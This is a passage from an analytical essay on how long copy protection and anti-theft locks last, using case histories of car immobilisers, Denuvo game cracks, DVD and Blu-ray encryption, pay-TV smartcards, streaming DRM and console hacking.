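| City car | −0.68 | −49% |
| Economy | −0.75 | −53% |
| Compact | −0.34 | −29% |
| Mid-size | −0.31 | −27% |
| Executive | −0.16 | −15% |

The estimate for executive cars is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. Before immobilisers became standard, thieves took nearly new executive cars about four times as often as nearly new city cars. So immobilisers worked best where thieves had least to gain. The theory predicts this when each theft takes separate effort. Someone who wants a ride home gives up, while a professional who can sell a €50,000 car makes the effort to get the key. According to British figures, theft for joyriding also largely disappeared there, but theft for resale did not.

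The Dutch study has some weaknesses. Van Ours and Vollaard left out luxury and sports cars, and they had to estimate how many cars of each model were on the road before 2002. Their estimate of thieves' shift to older cars is imprecise. Up to 10% of the cars built before the changeover may already have had an immobiliser, which would make the device look less effective than it was.

### How much of the fall in car theft did immobilisers cause?

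Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, thinks the Dutch estimate is far too low, for two reasons. The Dutch data start in 1995, when some of the most frequently stolen models probably already had immobilisers. Van Ours and Vollaard also measured thieves' shift to older cars while those cars were still plentiful. As they were scrapped, thieves had fewer easy alternatives.

Farrell's own evidence comes from the United States, where a 1984 law required manufacturers to mark the parts of frequently stolen models but exempted models with an effective anti-theft device. General Motors began fitting immobilisers in 1986 and over the next eight years put them on nearly all of its most frequently stolen models. Farrell compared these models with similar American ones that had no immobiliser. Between 1983–88 and 1992–95, the theft rate for new cars fell by 78% in the immobiliser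 group, from 9.5 to 2.1 per 1,000, and from 4.5 to 4.3 in the comparison group.

The General Motors models had high theft rates for six years in a row, so a natural fall from an unusually high rate can't explain much of the drop. The rate for the comparison models didn't rise, as it should have if thieves had switched to them and exaggerated the difference. The data cover only cars stolen in the year they were made, so they can't show how well the immobilisers prevented theft as the cars aged.

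Farrell concludes that immobilisers caused the entire 80% fall in American car theft between 1990 and 2020. But they spread slowly in the United States, where van Ours and Vollaard estimate that only about a third of cars on the road had one around 2010, compared with almost 90% in the Netherlands. An earlier American study found that car theft had fallen 49% by 2007 while the number of cars without immobilisers had fallen only 19%, and concluded that the devices had come too late and in too few cars to account for the decline. Farrell answers that most thieves targeted a small share of models, which got immobilisers first. That could well explain a fall much larger than the share of protected cars, but it doesn't rule out other causes, and the claim about the whole decline rests mainly on the timing. A large effect is better supported, since a 2015 review found that 15 of 16 studies in several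 countries reported less theft.

Farrell's figures also show that theft rates for Chryslers and Hondas rose as cars from General Motors and Ford, which had added protection earlier, became harder to steal. By 1994, a quarter of the new vehicles stolen were Chryslers.

### Erosion and repair

According to van Ours and Vollaard, thieves took about ten years to find an electronic way to start protected cars without the original key, and the method still required preparation and technical knowledge. The Dutch data stop in 2008, so they reflect little of any increase in theft this caused.

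Ignition locks that blocked the steering, an older device, lasted less well. American manufacturers added them at the end of the 1960s, and car theft fell by about a third in the 1970s. Thieves then learned to force the locks. By one estimate, as many as 80% of thefts by the mid-1980s involved a single well-known technique.

Immobilisers have kept theft down for longer, probably in part because manufacturers kept redesigning them. General Motors replaced its first version after people found weaknesses in it, and replaced a later one that was meant to be tamper-proof but wasn't. British industry standards went through six generations between 1993 and 2014. These redesigns reached drivers only as new cars replaced old ones, which takes ten to fifteen years, so they were a very slow form of update control. This was apparently fast enough when thieves had to deal with each car separately. It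 would be far too slow for a film or a game, where everyone can get a copy once one person breaks the protection.

### Hyundai and Kia

The United States never required immobilisers, and Hyundai and Kia were slow to fit them there. In 2011, immobilisers were standard on 17% of the two companies' American models and 92% of other brands', according to CarPro. Minnesota's attorney general said the companies installed them on cars for Canada and Mexico, TribLive reported. Canada had required them since 2007.

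Videos about stealing the unprotected cars then spread on social media. According to Automotive Dive, theft claims for Hyundais and Kias in the second half of 2023 were 11 times as high as in the first half of 2020 and eight times as high as for other brands. In Minneapolis, thefts of the two brands rose by 836% between 2021 and 2022, Newser reported.

This isn't a controlled study, and car crime changed in other ways during those years. But thefts of other brands, which faced the same thieves, didn't rise nearly as much. The affected cars had been easy to steal for a decade. Once the videos had shown the method to a large number of people, learning it took almost no effort, and the cars had no device to keep each theft difficult.

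In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering a free software update that worked as a partial immobiliser. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body for American insurers, compared insurance claims for cars with and without the update. Its first evaluation, with data to the end of 2023, found 64% fewer thefts of whole vehicles among upgraded cars, according to ABC News' *Software upgrades for Hyundai, Kia help cut theft rates*. In a later analysis the reduction was 52%, and all types of theft claim were 46% lower, The Drive reported. The reduction may have shrunk because thieves were adapting or because the later group of upgraded cars was different. Owners chose whether to get the update, so some of the benefit could be due to upgraded cars having more careful owners.

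Owners had every reason to want this update, but only about 60% of eligible cars had it by July 2024. Some models couldn't receive it because they had no alarm system. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* adds that the update worked only if drivers locked the car with the key fob, and many were used to locking it with the switch on the door.

In December 2025 the companies settled with a coalition of 35 state attorneys general, led by the Minnesota Attorney General (2025). The states alleged that thieves could easily bypass the software update, according to West Side Spirit's *AG James Announces Car Theft Settlement with Hyundai & Kia*. One man at the announcement had had his car stolen nine times, seven of them after the update. The companies agreed to put immobilisers in all future cars sold in the United States and to offer a free metal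 guard for the ignition on about 7 million existing ones. Installing the guards could cost more than $500 million, according to Fox Business' *Hyundai, Kia to spend millions fixing anti-theft technology*. That would be about $70 per car if every owner accepted, compared with €50 to build in an immobiliser at the factory, according to the Dutch study. Many owners will probably not accept the offer, which expires a year after they receive notice.

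### How long copy protection on PC games needs to last

Denuvo, an Austrian company, sells software that publishers add to PC games to prevent tampering and unpaid copying. A crack is an altered version of a game that runs without the protection. Crackers have mostly had to work on one game at a time, but once they publish a crack, anyone can copy it.

William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much revenue a publisher loses when a game is cracked. The study covered 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. Crackers broke the protection on some games within days, and on others much later or never. Volckmann treated the timing as largely random and compared the revenue of games before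 and after a crack with that of games of the same age that had not yet been cracked.

Weekly sales figures are seldom public, so Volckmann used Steam user reviews and player counts as proxies, as Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* notes. If a steady fraction of buyers write reviews, a 20% fall in new reviews indicates a 20% fall in sales, even if nobody knows what that fraction is. Pirates should add little to either measure, since they mostly play outside Steam. The proxies would be misleading if a crack changed how often paying customers write reviews, for instance by starting an argument about DRM. They also miss sales in other shops.

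A crack that appeared in the first week cost about 20% of revenue, and one that appeared after six weeks cost about 5%. After twelve weeks a crack made practically no difference, because most games earn very little by then. Reports of the study differ slightly on the average loss. Slashdot gives 19%, while heise online's *Games* gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks.

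If a game would earn $10 million uncracked, a crack in the first week would cost the publisher about $2 million, and a crack after six weeks about $500,000. Protection that lasts only six weeks therefore prevents three-quarters of the loss from a first-week crack, even if six weeks seems a short time to first break.

This supports the prediction that tamper resistance for copyable content provides its benefit before the first break. It also gives some support to Biddle and colleagues' argument that sellers can compete with free copies, since publishers kept about 80% of their revenue even when a free copy was available from the first week. Volckmann concludes that publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks at almost no cost, and might gain some customers who dislike DRM. That would be a planned withdrawal, made after the restriction had served its purpose.

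The study is less useful to a publisher deciding whether to use Denuvo at all. Every game in the sample had it, so the results show how much a crack costs the publisher, not how the same games would have sold without protection. A full estimate of Denuvo's value would also subtract the licence fee and the sales lost because some people refuse to buy games with DRM.

### Did crackers go for the most valuable games?

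Volckmann found that crackers did not break the protection on expensive and popular games first, which suggests that incentive does not determine how long protection lasts. Heise online reports that neither price nor user ratings predicted how quickly a crack appeared.

That counts against a simple incentive explanation, but a more careful one could still be true. Players who save $60 on a game don't usually pay the cracker, who may care more about reputation or the challenge. The sample also has a limited range, because publishers are unlikely to pay for Denuvo on a game they expect nobody to want. Perhaps almost every game in it was worth cracking, and the order depended on which ones the few capable people happened to try and how difficult each was. Incentive could then explain why crackers attack big commercial games at all, but not which games are cracked first.

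Volckmann's estimate of lost revenue depends on the same finding, that cracking wasn't linked to a game's price or ratings. If crackers had gone for the likely bestsellers first, cracked and intact games would have had different sales trends from the start. The finding makes that less likely, but it doesn't rule out other differences between the two groups. For example, a publisher that installed the protection more carefully may also have put more effort into marketing.

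### The 2026 cracks and the lawsuit

Denuvo has become less effective since Volckmann's data ended. *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks* (McNally, 2026) describes it as having long been the only way to keep a big PC game off pirate sites in the first minutes after release. *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* (Van der Sar) reports that a new kind of bypass early in 2026 let pirates play Denuvo games on the day they came out. Denuvo's parent company, Irdeto, promised a countermeasure. Volckmann estimates that cracks this early cost publishers the most.

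The new bypasses required users to weaken the security of their own computers. An anonymous cracker called voices38 was meanwhile publishing conventional cracks that didn't require this, and Van der Sar attributes much of their popularity to the difference. Both kinds of copy were free, so even a little extra trouble or risk on each computer seems to affect what pirates choose. A release-day bypass may therefore take fewer sales from a publisher than a conventional crack would.

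Over about a year, voices38 cracked nearly 40 games, according to 3DM's *Denuvo起诉破解大神voices38 首次通过法律手段应对D加密破解* (2026). The pace increased over the summer, and in early September five cracks came out on one day. A technical fix had evidently not stopped the cracks, and in mid-September Denuvo took legal action.

Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California over 26 games, including *Hogwarts Legacy* and *Black Myth: Wukong*. 3DM describes the suit as the first time Denuvo has taken a cracker to court. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in the games, so it relies on section 1201, the American ban on breaking digital locks, and claims harm to its own business. It wants damages and a permanent order against cracking any present or future game that uses its protection. The lack of a copyright claim is unusual, since all 12 suits in Weinberg's count included one.

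In early October, Denuvo was still trying to identify voices38, the cracker it is suing, according to Wilson's *Denuvo seeks to unmask ‘voices38’ in ongoing DRM‑cracking lawsuit*. It has found accounts on Reddit, Discord and Steam that may belong to voices38 and plans to demand the owner's details from the companies that run them. The cracker responded by promising to crack the tool again, according to GamesRadar+'s *Facing lawsuit from Denuvo, pirate who cracked the anti-piracy tool*.

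If Denuvo wins, voices38 could owe $65,000, assuming one violation for each of the 26 games at the statutory maximum of $2,500. A court could award more if it counted violations differently or if Denuvo proved larger losses. But punishment is unlikely while voices38 stays anonymous, and voices38's promise to carry on suggests that voices38 thinks so too. People with less confidence in their anonymity may have stopped without announcing it.

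Lawsuits are also slow compared with the period that matters to a publisher. A game released on the day Denuvo filed its complaint would reach the end of Volckmann's twelve weeks in early December, so even a complete victory would do little for the 26 games in the case. A win could help later games more. Few people seem able to crack Denuvo, much as a small number of users supplied most of Gnutella's files, so losing one cracker might delay cracks by weeks.

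## Case histories of copy protection for film and television

The effect of update control is easier to isolate in film and television than in most industries. Since the 1990s, studios and broadcasters have used locks to restrict much the same material and viewers, but their ability to repair a broken lock has ranged from none to almost complete. The quality of the locks, the speed of home internet connections and the price of legal viewing also changed, so the comparison isolates the effect only partly.

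| System | Introduced | First public break | Repair available | Copying afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD | 1996 | October 1999 | None | All discs open to copying, though sales stayed strong |
| HD DVD and Blu-ray, with revocable keys | 2006 | December 2006 | New keys, on new discs only | Pirates could copy the repaired discs before they went on sale |
| BD+, extra code on some Blu-ray discs | October 2007 | November 2007 in part, March 2008 for most titles | New code, on new discs only | New versions held for weeks |
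| DirecTV satellite cards | 1994 | Soon after launch | Updates by satellite, replacement cards | Mass cut-offs, then new pirate cards |
| Streaming in web browsers | In all major browsers by 2017 | Repeated breaks, no clear first date | New software, or no key at the next viewing | No reliable figures |

### DVD

Hollywood refused to release its best films on DVD without copy protection, so the designers added the Content Scramble System, or CSS, at the last minute. The 2008 edition of Ross Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* repeats a story that they had two weeks to do it. The designers also kept the keys short to satisfy American export rules.

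Each manufacturer of DVD players had at least one secret key, and by 1999 there were 409 of these keys. Every disc carried 409 encrypted copies of the key to its contents, one for each player key, so any licensed player could decrypt one. If a manufacturer's key leaked, the studios could in theory leave the matching copy off future discs, and that company's players would not play new films. The studios hoped this threat would make manufacturers guard their keys.

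A design flaw in DVD encryption meant that anyone who had one player key could find all the others, so leaving a compromised key off new discs would have achieved nothing. It would also have forced millions of honest customers to buy new players. Anderson expected that governments would have rushed through laws to stop the industry if it had tried.

In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. CSS, the copy protection on DVDs, had lasted three years, which Anderson thought was surprisingly long for such a weak design. The restriction itself created part of the demand for DeCSS. The industry's rules didn't allow for DVD software on Linux, a free operating system, so its millions of users couldn't play films they had bought. Kutiš also traces DeCSS to this problem.

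The industry couldn't alter the discs and players it had already sold, so it went to court. American judges banned websites from posting the program, and people responded by printing it on T-shirts and putting it into songs. Norway prosecuted Johansen, who won on appeal in 2003.

After the copy protection on DVDs was broken, people did copy films at home, but a film took up about four gigabytes and took hours to send even over DSL. In 2008, more than eight years later, Disney was making most of its money from DVDs, so the break clearly didn't ruin the business. It is harder to tell whether the broken protection still helped, since the studios didn't sell the same films without it for comparison.

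### How key revocation works

HD DVD and Blu-ray, two rival high-definition formats, both used the Advanced Access Content System, or AACS. Its designers wanted to be able to shut out a single player instead of a whole brand. They did this by giving each player many keys, most of which it shares with other players. A simplified version with eight players works like this:

1. The licensing authority arranges the players like the entrants in a knockout tournament, in four pairs, two groups of four and one group of eight. Each group has a secret key. A player stores the keys of all its groups and one key that no other player has. Player 3 therefore has four keys: its own, one for players 3 and 4, one for players 1 to 4, and one for all eight.
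2. Until there is a leak, each disc carries the film's key locked with the key that all eight players share.
3. The authority learns that pirates have the keys from player 3, so it stops using all four of them.
4. New discs carry three locked copies of the film's key. Players 5 to 8 can open the first, players 1 and 2 the second, and player 4 the third. Player 3 can't open any of them.
5. Discs that are already in shops and homes don't change, so the leaked keys still open them.

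With about a billion players, this tree would have 30 levels, and shutting out one player would take only 30 locked copies. The real system uses a more efficient kind of tree and adds further keys between the player and the film. The official specification, AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), calls the data on the disc that does this job a Media Key Block. Eurocrypt, a pay-TV system, used a similar tree. Its operator needed fewer than fifty broadcast messages to replace the master key for ten million subscribers while leaving out one leaked card.

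Revocation depends on knowing which player's keys the pirates used, which is difficult if they release films but keep the keys secret. AACS therefore lets a disc carry up to 32 segments of a film in as many as eight slightly different versions, and a player's keys determine which versions it can unlock. The versions in a pirated copy would then point to the player it came from. The studios had not used this feature by 2008, but they had marked the preview discs they sent to Academy Award voters. In 2004 an actor had to pay $300,000 after investigators traced leaked films to his copies, and Anderson reports that voters were more careful afterwards.

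### AACS and its three-month repairs

Keys for individual films began to circulate in December 2006, and the first key from a player appeared online in late February 2007. The first discs that revoked the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May, according to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007). The repair took so long partly because the licence gave manufacturers 90 days' notice of any revocation so they could update their players first.

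Some customers got the new discs early and confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked. But on 17 May SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, updated its program to copy the new discs. It had apparently obtained a key from a different player and kept it secret until the authority had revoked the others. The authority could revoke this key too, but only on discs made after another 90 days. Revocation had worked as its designers intended, but the new films could already be copied when they went on sale.

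A shorter notice period would have helped only a little. Princeton CITP estimated that making and shipping new discs would always take at least several weeks, while a pirate with spare keys could switch to one immediately. AACS also allowed studios to use different intermediate keys for different sets of discs, but many used the same one for everything, so each leak unlocked all the films published up to the next change.

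The authority might sometimes do better not to revoke a key. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) describes a hypothetical pirate who has a player's keys but releases only a few films a week to avoid losing access to new ones. Once the authority revokes the keys, the pirate has no reason to keep them secret and can publish them, which would let others decrypt every disc already sold. The authority therefore has to weigh protecting new films against protecting old ones. A clever pirate would release films just slowly enough that revocation isn't worthwhile.

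A companion post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series turned the contest into a formula. Let C be the average time pirates need to compromise another player. Let L be the commercial lifetime of a disc, defined as the time in which the value of protecting it falls by about 63%. If both sides play as well as they can, the studios keep roughly

C / (C + L)

of the extra revenue that unbreakable protection would bring them. If C is three weeks and L is twelve weeks, they keep 20%. If both are equal, they keep half.

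The post's guess was that C would be weeks and L months, which would be bad for AACS. The PC games Volckmann studied had a shorter commercial life. The cost of a crack fell by three-quarters in about six weeks, which implies an L of a little over four weeks. If films were similar, a C of three weeks would let the studios keep about 40%. The model overstates the effectiveness of AACS by leaving out the 90-day delay. But it also assumes that a break destroys all the remaining value of protecting a disc, which understates the effectiveness of AACS if many buyers never look for a pirated copy.

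### BD+ and the ten-year forecast

Some Blu-ray discs had a second layer of protection called BD+. Each player contained a small virtual machine, a program that imitates a separate computer, which ran protective code from the disc. The studio wrote the code and could change it for every film. Anderson liked BD+ because it addressed an incentive problem. Studios lose money from copying, but under earlier systems they had to rely on electronics companies for protection. With BD+, a studio could respond to a break itself, for example by making its next disc refuse to play on a compromised player or play there only at low resolution.

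In July 2007 the analyst Richard Doherty predicted that BD+ probably wouldn't be breached for ten years, according to Slashdot's *Blu-ray BD+ Cracked*. Audioholics quoted a fuller version of his prediction, in which he added that any breach would affect only "one film and one player".

The first BD+ discs came out in October 2007. On 7 November, Engadget's *SlySoft's latest AnyDVD beta cracks BD+* (2007) reported that SlySoft had defeated the system, but this was only partly true. BetaNews' *Some Blu-ray BD+ Equipped Discs Now Duplicable, But For How Long?* reported that users had trouble copying *Fantastic Four*, *Spider-Man 3* and three other films, which together made up most of the BD+ titles then on sale. On 19 March 2008, SlySoft announced a version that could remove the protection, and BetaNews' *SlySoft's AnyDVD cracks BD+...again* (2008) called the earlier claim technically untrue.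 BD+ lasted about one month or about five, depending on what counts as a break, and both figures are far from the forecast.

Changing the code helped the next release. Beyond3D's *SlySoft cracks first generation BD+ encryption schemes* reported that the newest BD+ title in March, *Hitman*, kept its full protection when most of the others lost theirs. But the revised version was broken soon afterwards, and SlySoft broke a third version about a month after its release, according to TechSpot. SlySoft's program could then copy every Blu-ray film on the market.

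How long a version protects a film depends on when the disc comes out. If the version lasts a month, a disc released on the first day is protected for the whole month, one released halfway through is protected for two weeks, and one released after the break is unprotected until the studio has new code ready. The damage also went well beyond the one film and one player in Doherty's forecast, because the same program worked on many titles.

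BD+ may also have benefited its backers by winning a studio's trust, which can be commercially valuable even if the protection soon fails. Digital Trends reported that BD+ helped persuade Twentieth Century Fox to support Blu-ray, and Anderson thought in early 2008 that it had helped Blu-ray defeat HD DVD.

### Pay-TV smartcards

A pay-TV operator sells continuing access, so it can cut off a customer who refuses a security fix. Fixes were also fairly cheap, because the expensive descrambling circuit was in the set-top box and the secrets were in a smartcard that the operator could replace by post. But a new card still cost several dollars, and subscriptions usually brought in less than $20 a month. Operators didn't want to replace cards more than once a year, which was too slow to keep up with the pirates.

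Between card replacements, operators used electronic countermeasures, signals that disable pirate cards. One of the more effective kinds included a short program in the broadcast for the card to run. Forged cards never behaved exactly like genuine ones, so the operator could choose a calculation that gave a different answer on a forgery and left its owner with a scrambled picture.

The timing of countermeasures also mattered. *Copyright and DRM* explains why an operator might let one pirate build up a large customer base before disabling the pirate's cards. By then the pirate would have driven out rivals, and the failure would make customers wary of buying another card. But if the operator waited too long, the pirate might have enough money to become a lasting problem. One cable station identified pirates' customers by advertising a free T-shirt and hiding the phone number from its legitimate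 viewers.

DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster, fought pirates for years. US customs agents ran an undercover business that sold 3,577 illegal DirecTV cards before they ended the operation in June 1999. In early July DirecTV disabled all the cards that the agents had sold through their website. Individual cards cost $325 to $425 on the black market, according to the US Department of Justice. Someone who bought a card for $375 and had it disabled after six months would have paid more than $60 a month. So a countermeasure could make piracy less attractive even if pirates soon had a new card to sell.

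The best-known countermeasure took much longer to prepare. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) reported that DirecTV had sent 63 small updates to one generation of its cards by November 2000. Owners of pirate cards couldn't safely ignore the updates, because DirecTV also reprogrammed its receivers to reject cards without the latest ones. Together, the updates formed a program that could permanently disable a hacked card. DirecTV activated it on 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl.

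DirecTV's countermeasure against pirate cards cut off free television for more than 200,000 viewers, most of them in Canada, according to Sound & Vision's *The DirecTV Empire Strikes back*. American law banned the cards, but Canadian law didn't, since DirecTV had no licence to broadcast there. The countermeasure worked in both countries. NextTV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* reported a website's estimate that the countermeasure had disabled 75% to 80% of hacked cards.

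DirecTV's Black Sunday countermeasure didn't end the piracy. One existing technique still worked, and hacked versions of the next generation of cards were already on sale. NextTV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* reported that dozens of websites were soon offering workarounds. DirecTV's spokesman called such measures "a short-term solution" in the Los Angeles Business Journal.

In 2002 DirecTV began sending out its fourth generation of cards in eight years. It planned to distribute more than 15 million of them over six months, at a cost of "several tens of millions of dollars", according to NextTV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again*. That comes to a few dollars for each of its just over 10 million customers. Once everyone had a new card, DirecTV could turn off the old signal, which would disable every pirate card that relied on it.

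Anderson's 2008 edition reported that nobody appeared to have broken any of the major pay-TV systems since 2005. Update control was at most part of the reason, because operators had also made their cards harder to attack, hired many of the laboratories still capable of attacking them, and pursued the main commercial pirates through the courts. Not every operator had stopped replacing cards, either. DISH Network, DirecTV's main American rival, was midway through a swap in early 2009.

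### Streaming

A streaming service sends the film in encrypted form and supplies the key separately, in a licence that only the customer's player software can open. The licence also sets out what the customer may do with the film. The player has to request the licence online, so the service can refuse a device it no longer trusts. A disc, by contrast, permanently gives the customer the film and everything an approved player needs to unlock it. A streaming service can change the protection on its whole catalogue, including films it released years ago.

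A company can also replace the player software. Microsoft kept the sensitive part of its Windows media system in a component that it could change through ordinary Windows updates, and it moved the code around from month to month. People occasionally reverse engineered the component, and Microsoft responded by changing it. Apple did much the same when programs appeared that unlocked songs from its iTunes shop. Anderson thinks this approach can work moderately well if the people maintaining the software are capable and motivated, but very often they aren't.

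Viewers and software makers can't easily refuse the restriction. Since 2017 web browsers have needed Google's Widevine software to play services such as Netflix. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, was the last major browser developer to accept this kind of protection. It did so because it concluded that most of its users would otherwise switch to another browser. In 2020 Google stopped supplying Widevine to open-source browsers. Streaming has both strong update control and a high concentration of suppliers, so we can't tell from its record which matters more.

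Streaming also reduced what viewers gain by copying, because someone who already pays a monthly fee for thousands of films saves little by pirating one more. If people copy less now, the reason may be the price and convenience that Biddle and colleagues recommended rather than the online checks. Those checks also have no effect on a film that is already circulating as an unprotected file.

### Does DRM always fail, or does it buy time?

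The disc systems that the industry could repair broke sooner than CSS, which it couldn't. CSS lasted three years, AACS less than a year and BD+ at most about five months. This suggests that the ability to repair a restriction does little to delay the first break. It probably didn't cause the earlier breaks, since by 2006 pirates had more experience and a company was making money by selling copying software. The value of a repair depends on how quickly it arrives and how much it covers. AACS repairs took three months and covered only new discs, while DirecTV could reach its existing customers by satellite and make an old card useless.

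Kutiš argues that DRM always fails. A 2007 survey found that every existing DRM system had been cracked, and Kutiš saw no change by 2012. DRM fails because a buyer who can play a protected film already has the locked film, the method of unlocking it and the key. Kutiš adds that strict DRM may encourage piracy. The game *Spore*, which allowed only three activations, was the most pirated game of 2008, but this is weak evidence because a popular game might have topped the list anyway. Kutiš also cites a study from Rice and Duke universities in which piracy fell when a seller dropped DRM, but that result came from a theoretical model, not from data on customers' behavior.

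The evidence that DRM gives temporary protection comes mainly from pay-TV, where Sky lost little of its revenue to pirate cards and DirecTV repeatedly cut off large numbers of pirates. On discs, each repair prevented copying for a few weeks at most, and sometimes not at all. Every disc system failed to keep films from being copied, but pay-TV operators could tolerate repeated breaks because each repair restored their control over the next broadcast.

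There is less evidence that a weak lock deters casual copying. Anderson wrote in 2008 that even "a modest bar to copying" affects the business, and gives an example from a job at a software company in 1981. Every few months, the company's stock-control program displayed a fault message asking the customer to call technical support, where staff checked the licence. A customer who understood the trick could easily have defeated it, but the message was usually seen by a junior clerk, who called. The protection on videocassettes was also easy to defeat, yet by 2000 recorded cassettes brought in most of the income of companies like Disney. It is unclear whether the small obstacle was enough or most customers would have paid without it.

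A lock can also reduce its owner's sales. Two of the Princeton researchers couldn't play their own HD DVDs on their computers because AACS rejected the video cards. Princeton CITP reasoned that if such losses exceeded the gains from preventing copying, a rational studio would release its discs without AACS. By that logic, the film industry's continued use of DRM suggests that it is profitable. But DRM also ties customers to a particular shop or device, and Anderson found that stronger DRM had benefited companies such as Apple more than the owners of the music and films. A company may therefore have good reason to keep using DRM even if it prevents very little copying.

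## Case histories of locked devices: game consoles, phones and graphics cards

A locked console or phone stays restricted until somebody alters that particular device, whereas a film needs copying only once. But the owner has years to work on the device at home, as with the smartcards that Schneier and Shostack studied. How long the lock lasts could depend on how hard it is to break or on how much owners want to break it. These explanations are difficult to tell apart, because a lock survives both when nobody attacks it and when nobody can defeat it. Consoles offer the best chance of separating them, since their locks have varied in quality and a few makers gave owners an official way to run their own software.

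### How long consoles have lasted

Console makers often sell the machine at a loss and earn the money back on games, so they want it to run only games they have approved. Pirates want free games, while hobbyists want to run their own programs, known as homebrew, or install Linux. The table gives separate dates where pirates and hobbyists succeeded at different times. Most of the early figures come from *Console Hacking 2010*, a set of slides by bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010) from the console-hacking group fail0verflow. Prado's *Breaking the console* covers many of the later breaks.

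| Console | Launch | First public break | Official way to run own software |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | 2000 | Added chips for copied games, date uncertain | Linux kit, sold separately |
| Xbox | 2001 | After 4 months | None |
| GameCube | 2001 | After 12 months | None |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | Copied games in 2006, homebrew after about 12 months | Hobbyist games for a yearly fee, from late 2006 |
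| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | August 2010 | Linux, until 2009 on new models and 2010 on old ones |
| Wii | 2006 | After 1 month | None |
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | Linux around the end of 2015, copied games by 2018 | None |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | Operating system in 2024, start-up hardware in 2026 | Developer mode, from 2016 |
| Switch | March 2017 | 2018 | None |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | October 2022, on older firmware | None |

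Even when a device is broken early, few owners may use the break. By late 2010 the group fail0verflow counted a million users of its main homebrew program for the Wii, or 1.4% of the roughly 73 million consoles sold. The count leaves out people who only fitted a chip to play copied discs. Nintendo issued nine firmware updates in three years, and by the group's account only one had a feature anyone would want. The rest mostly closed security holes. Nintendo had shipped about 30 million consoles with a flaw before correcting it in later production.

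### Did Linux protect the PlayStation 3?

Sony let owners of the PlayStation 3 install Linux through a feature called OtherOS. In September 2009 it began selling a slimmer model without the feature. George Hotz, an American hacker, announced in January 2010 that he had partly broken the console's security. In April Sony removed OtherOS from the older consoles through an update that owners needed for online play. In August a company announced a plug-in device that let the console run copied games and homebrew, and in December the hacking group fail0verflow explained in a talk how thoroughly the console's security had failed.

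The programmer Michael Steil, a guest speaker at that talk, argued that the console lasted so long because the people able to break it had little reason to try. He said that people hack consoles mainly to run Linux or homebrew, with piracy following as a side effect, and PlayStation 3 owners already had Linux (transcript, Chaos Communication Congress, *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail*, 2010). Measured from the launch of the slim model, the console lasted 12 months before it was hacked, the same as the Xbox 360. Steil warned the audience that correlation is not causation, but in *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010) he suggested that the PlayStation 3 might never have been hacked if Sony had kept OtherOS. A fail0verflow member similarly claimed on Slashdot (2010) that nobody competent had cared about the console until the slim model appeared.

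Better hardware is a poor alternative explanation for why the PlayStation 3 lasted nearly four times as long as the Xbox 360. Both consoles checked each piece of software before running it, but only the Xbox 360 encrypted its memory and had fuses to stop owners from reinstalling old, vulnerable firmware. The speakers thought highly of the Xbox 360's design, but they found that the PlayStation 3's disk encryption was close to useless and that Sony had made an elementary mistake in signing its software.

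One part of the console's security was strong, though: a program called a hypervisor, which kept Linux away from the rest of the machine. A commenter on Hacker News recalls that people attacked it from Linux for years before it was broken, while there was a much easier way in elsewhere. If so, Linux may have protected the console partly by drawing attackers to its best defence. This account casts doubt on the claim that nobody was trying. A reader at OSNews (2010) also objected that there had been many attempts before the slim model.

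The PlayStation 3 may also have had few attackers for reasons unrelated to Linux. The GameCube had weak security but lasted a year before it was hacked, and Steil attributes this to hackers being busy with the more powerful Xbox. The PlayStation 3 came out a year after the Xbox 360 and at the same time as the Wii, which was very easy to hack, so hackers may have been busy with those consoles first. Its games came on Blu-ray discs, which were expensive to copy in the early years. The slim model was also cheaper, and more people buy a cheaper console.

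The Linux hypothesis is weakest on piracy, because OtherOS did nothing for someone who wanted free games. Pirates could play copied discs on the Xbox 360 in 2006, before anyone could run homebrew on it. The fail0verflow speakers knew this but set it aside because they didn't care about piracy. The 12 months in their table is therefore how long hobbyists had to wait, although Microsoft had built the lock mainly to stop copying. The PlayStation 3 device of August 2010 was a commercial product with piracy as a key motive, as Steil conceded. The PlayStation 2 had official Linux and pirates still broke its protection, but its Linux kit came late and cost several hundred euros.

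Linux probably delayed the break. The timing fits, and capable people working hard for years would probably have found faults as bad as Sony's sooner. But this is one console, and the main witnesses were hackers who were angry with Sony and had reason to present their work as a response to its decision. The evidence doesn't show whether the delay was three years or a few months.

### The Xbox One

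Microsoft's engineers designed the Xbox One assuming that its owner was the attacker. Tony Chen, who worked on its security, described the design publicly in 2019. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), written by people who attended one of the talks, gives the reasoning. An owner can connect anything to the wires between chips, so the designers couldn't trust data from the disc drive, hard drive or even memory. They trusted only the main processor, because its physical features were too small for anyone to alter cheaply.

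The console's designers aimed to make modifying each console cost more than ten games, or about $600. They didn't try to stop every conceivable attack, because someone with a semiconductor maker's laboratory could get through almost anything. A player who would pirate eight games at $60 each would save $480, so they would have no financial reason to spend $600. The target does little to deter someone who would pirate fifty games or who attacks the console out of curiosity.

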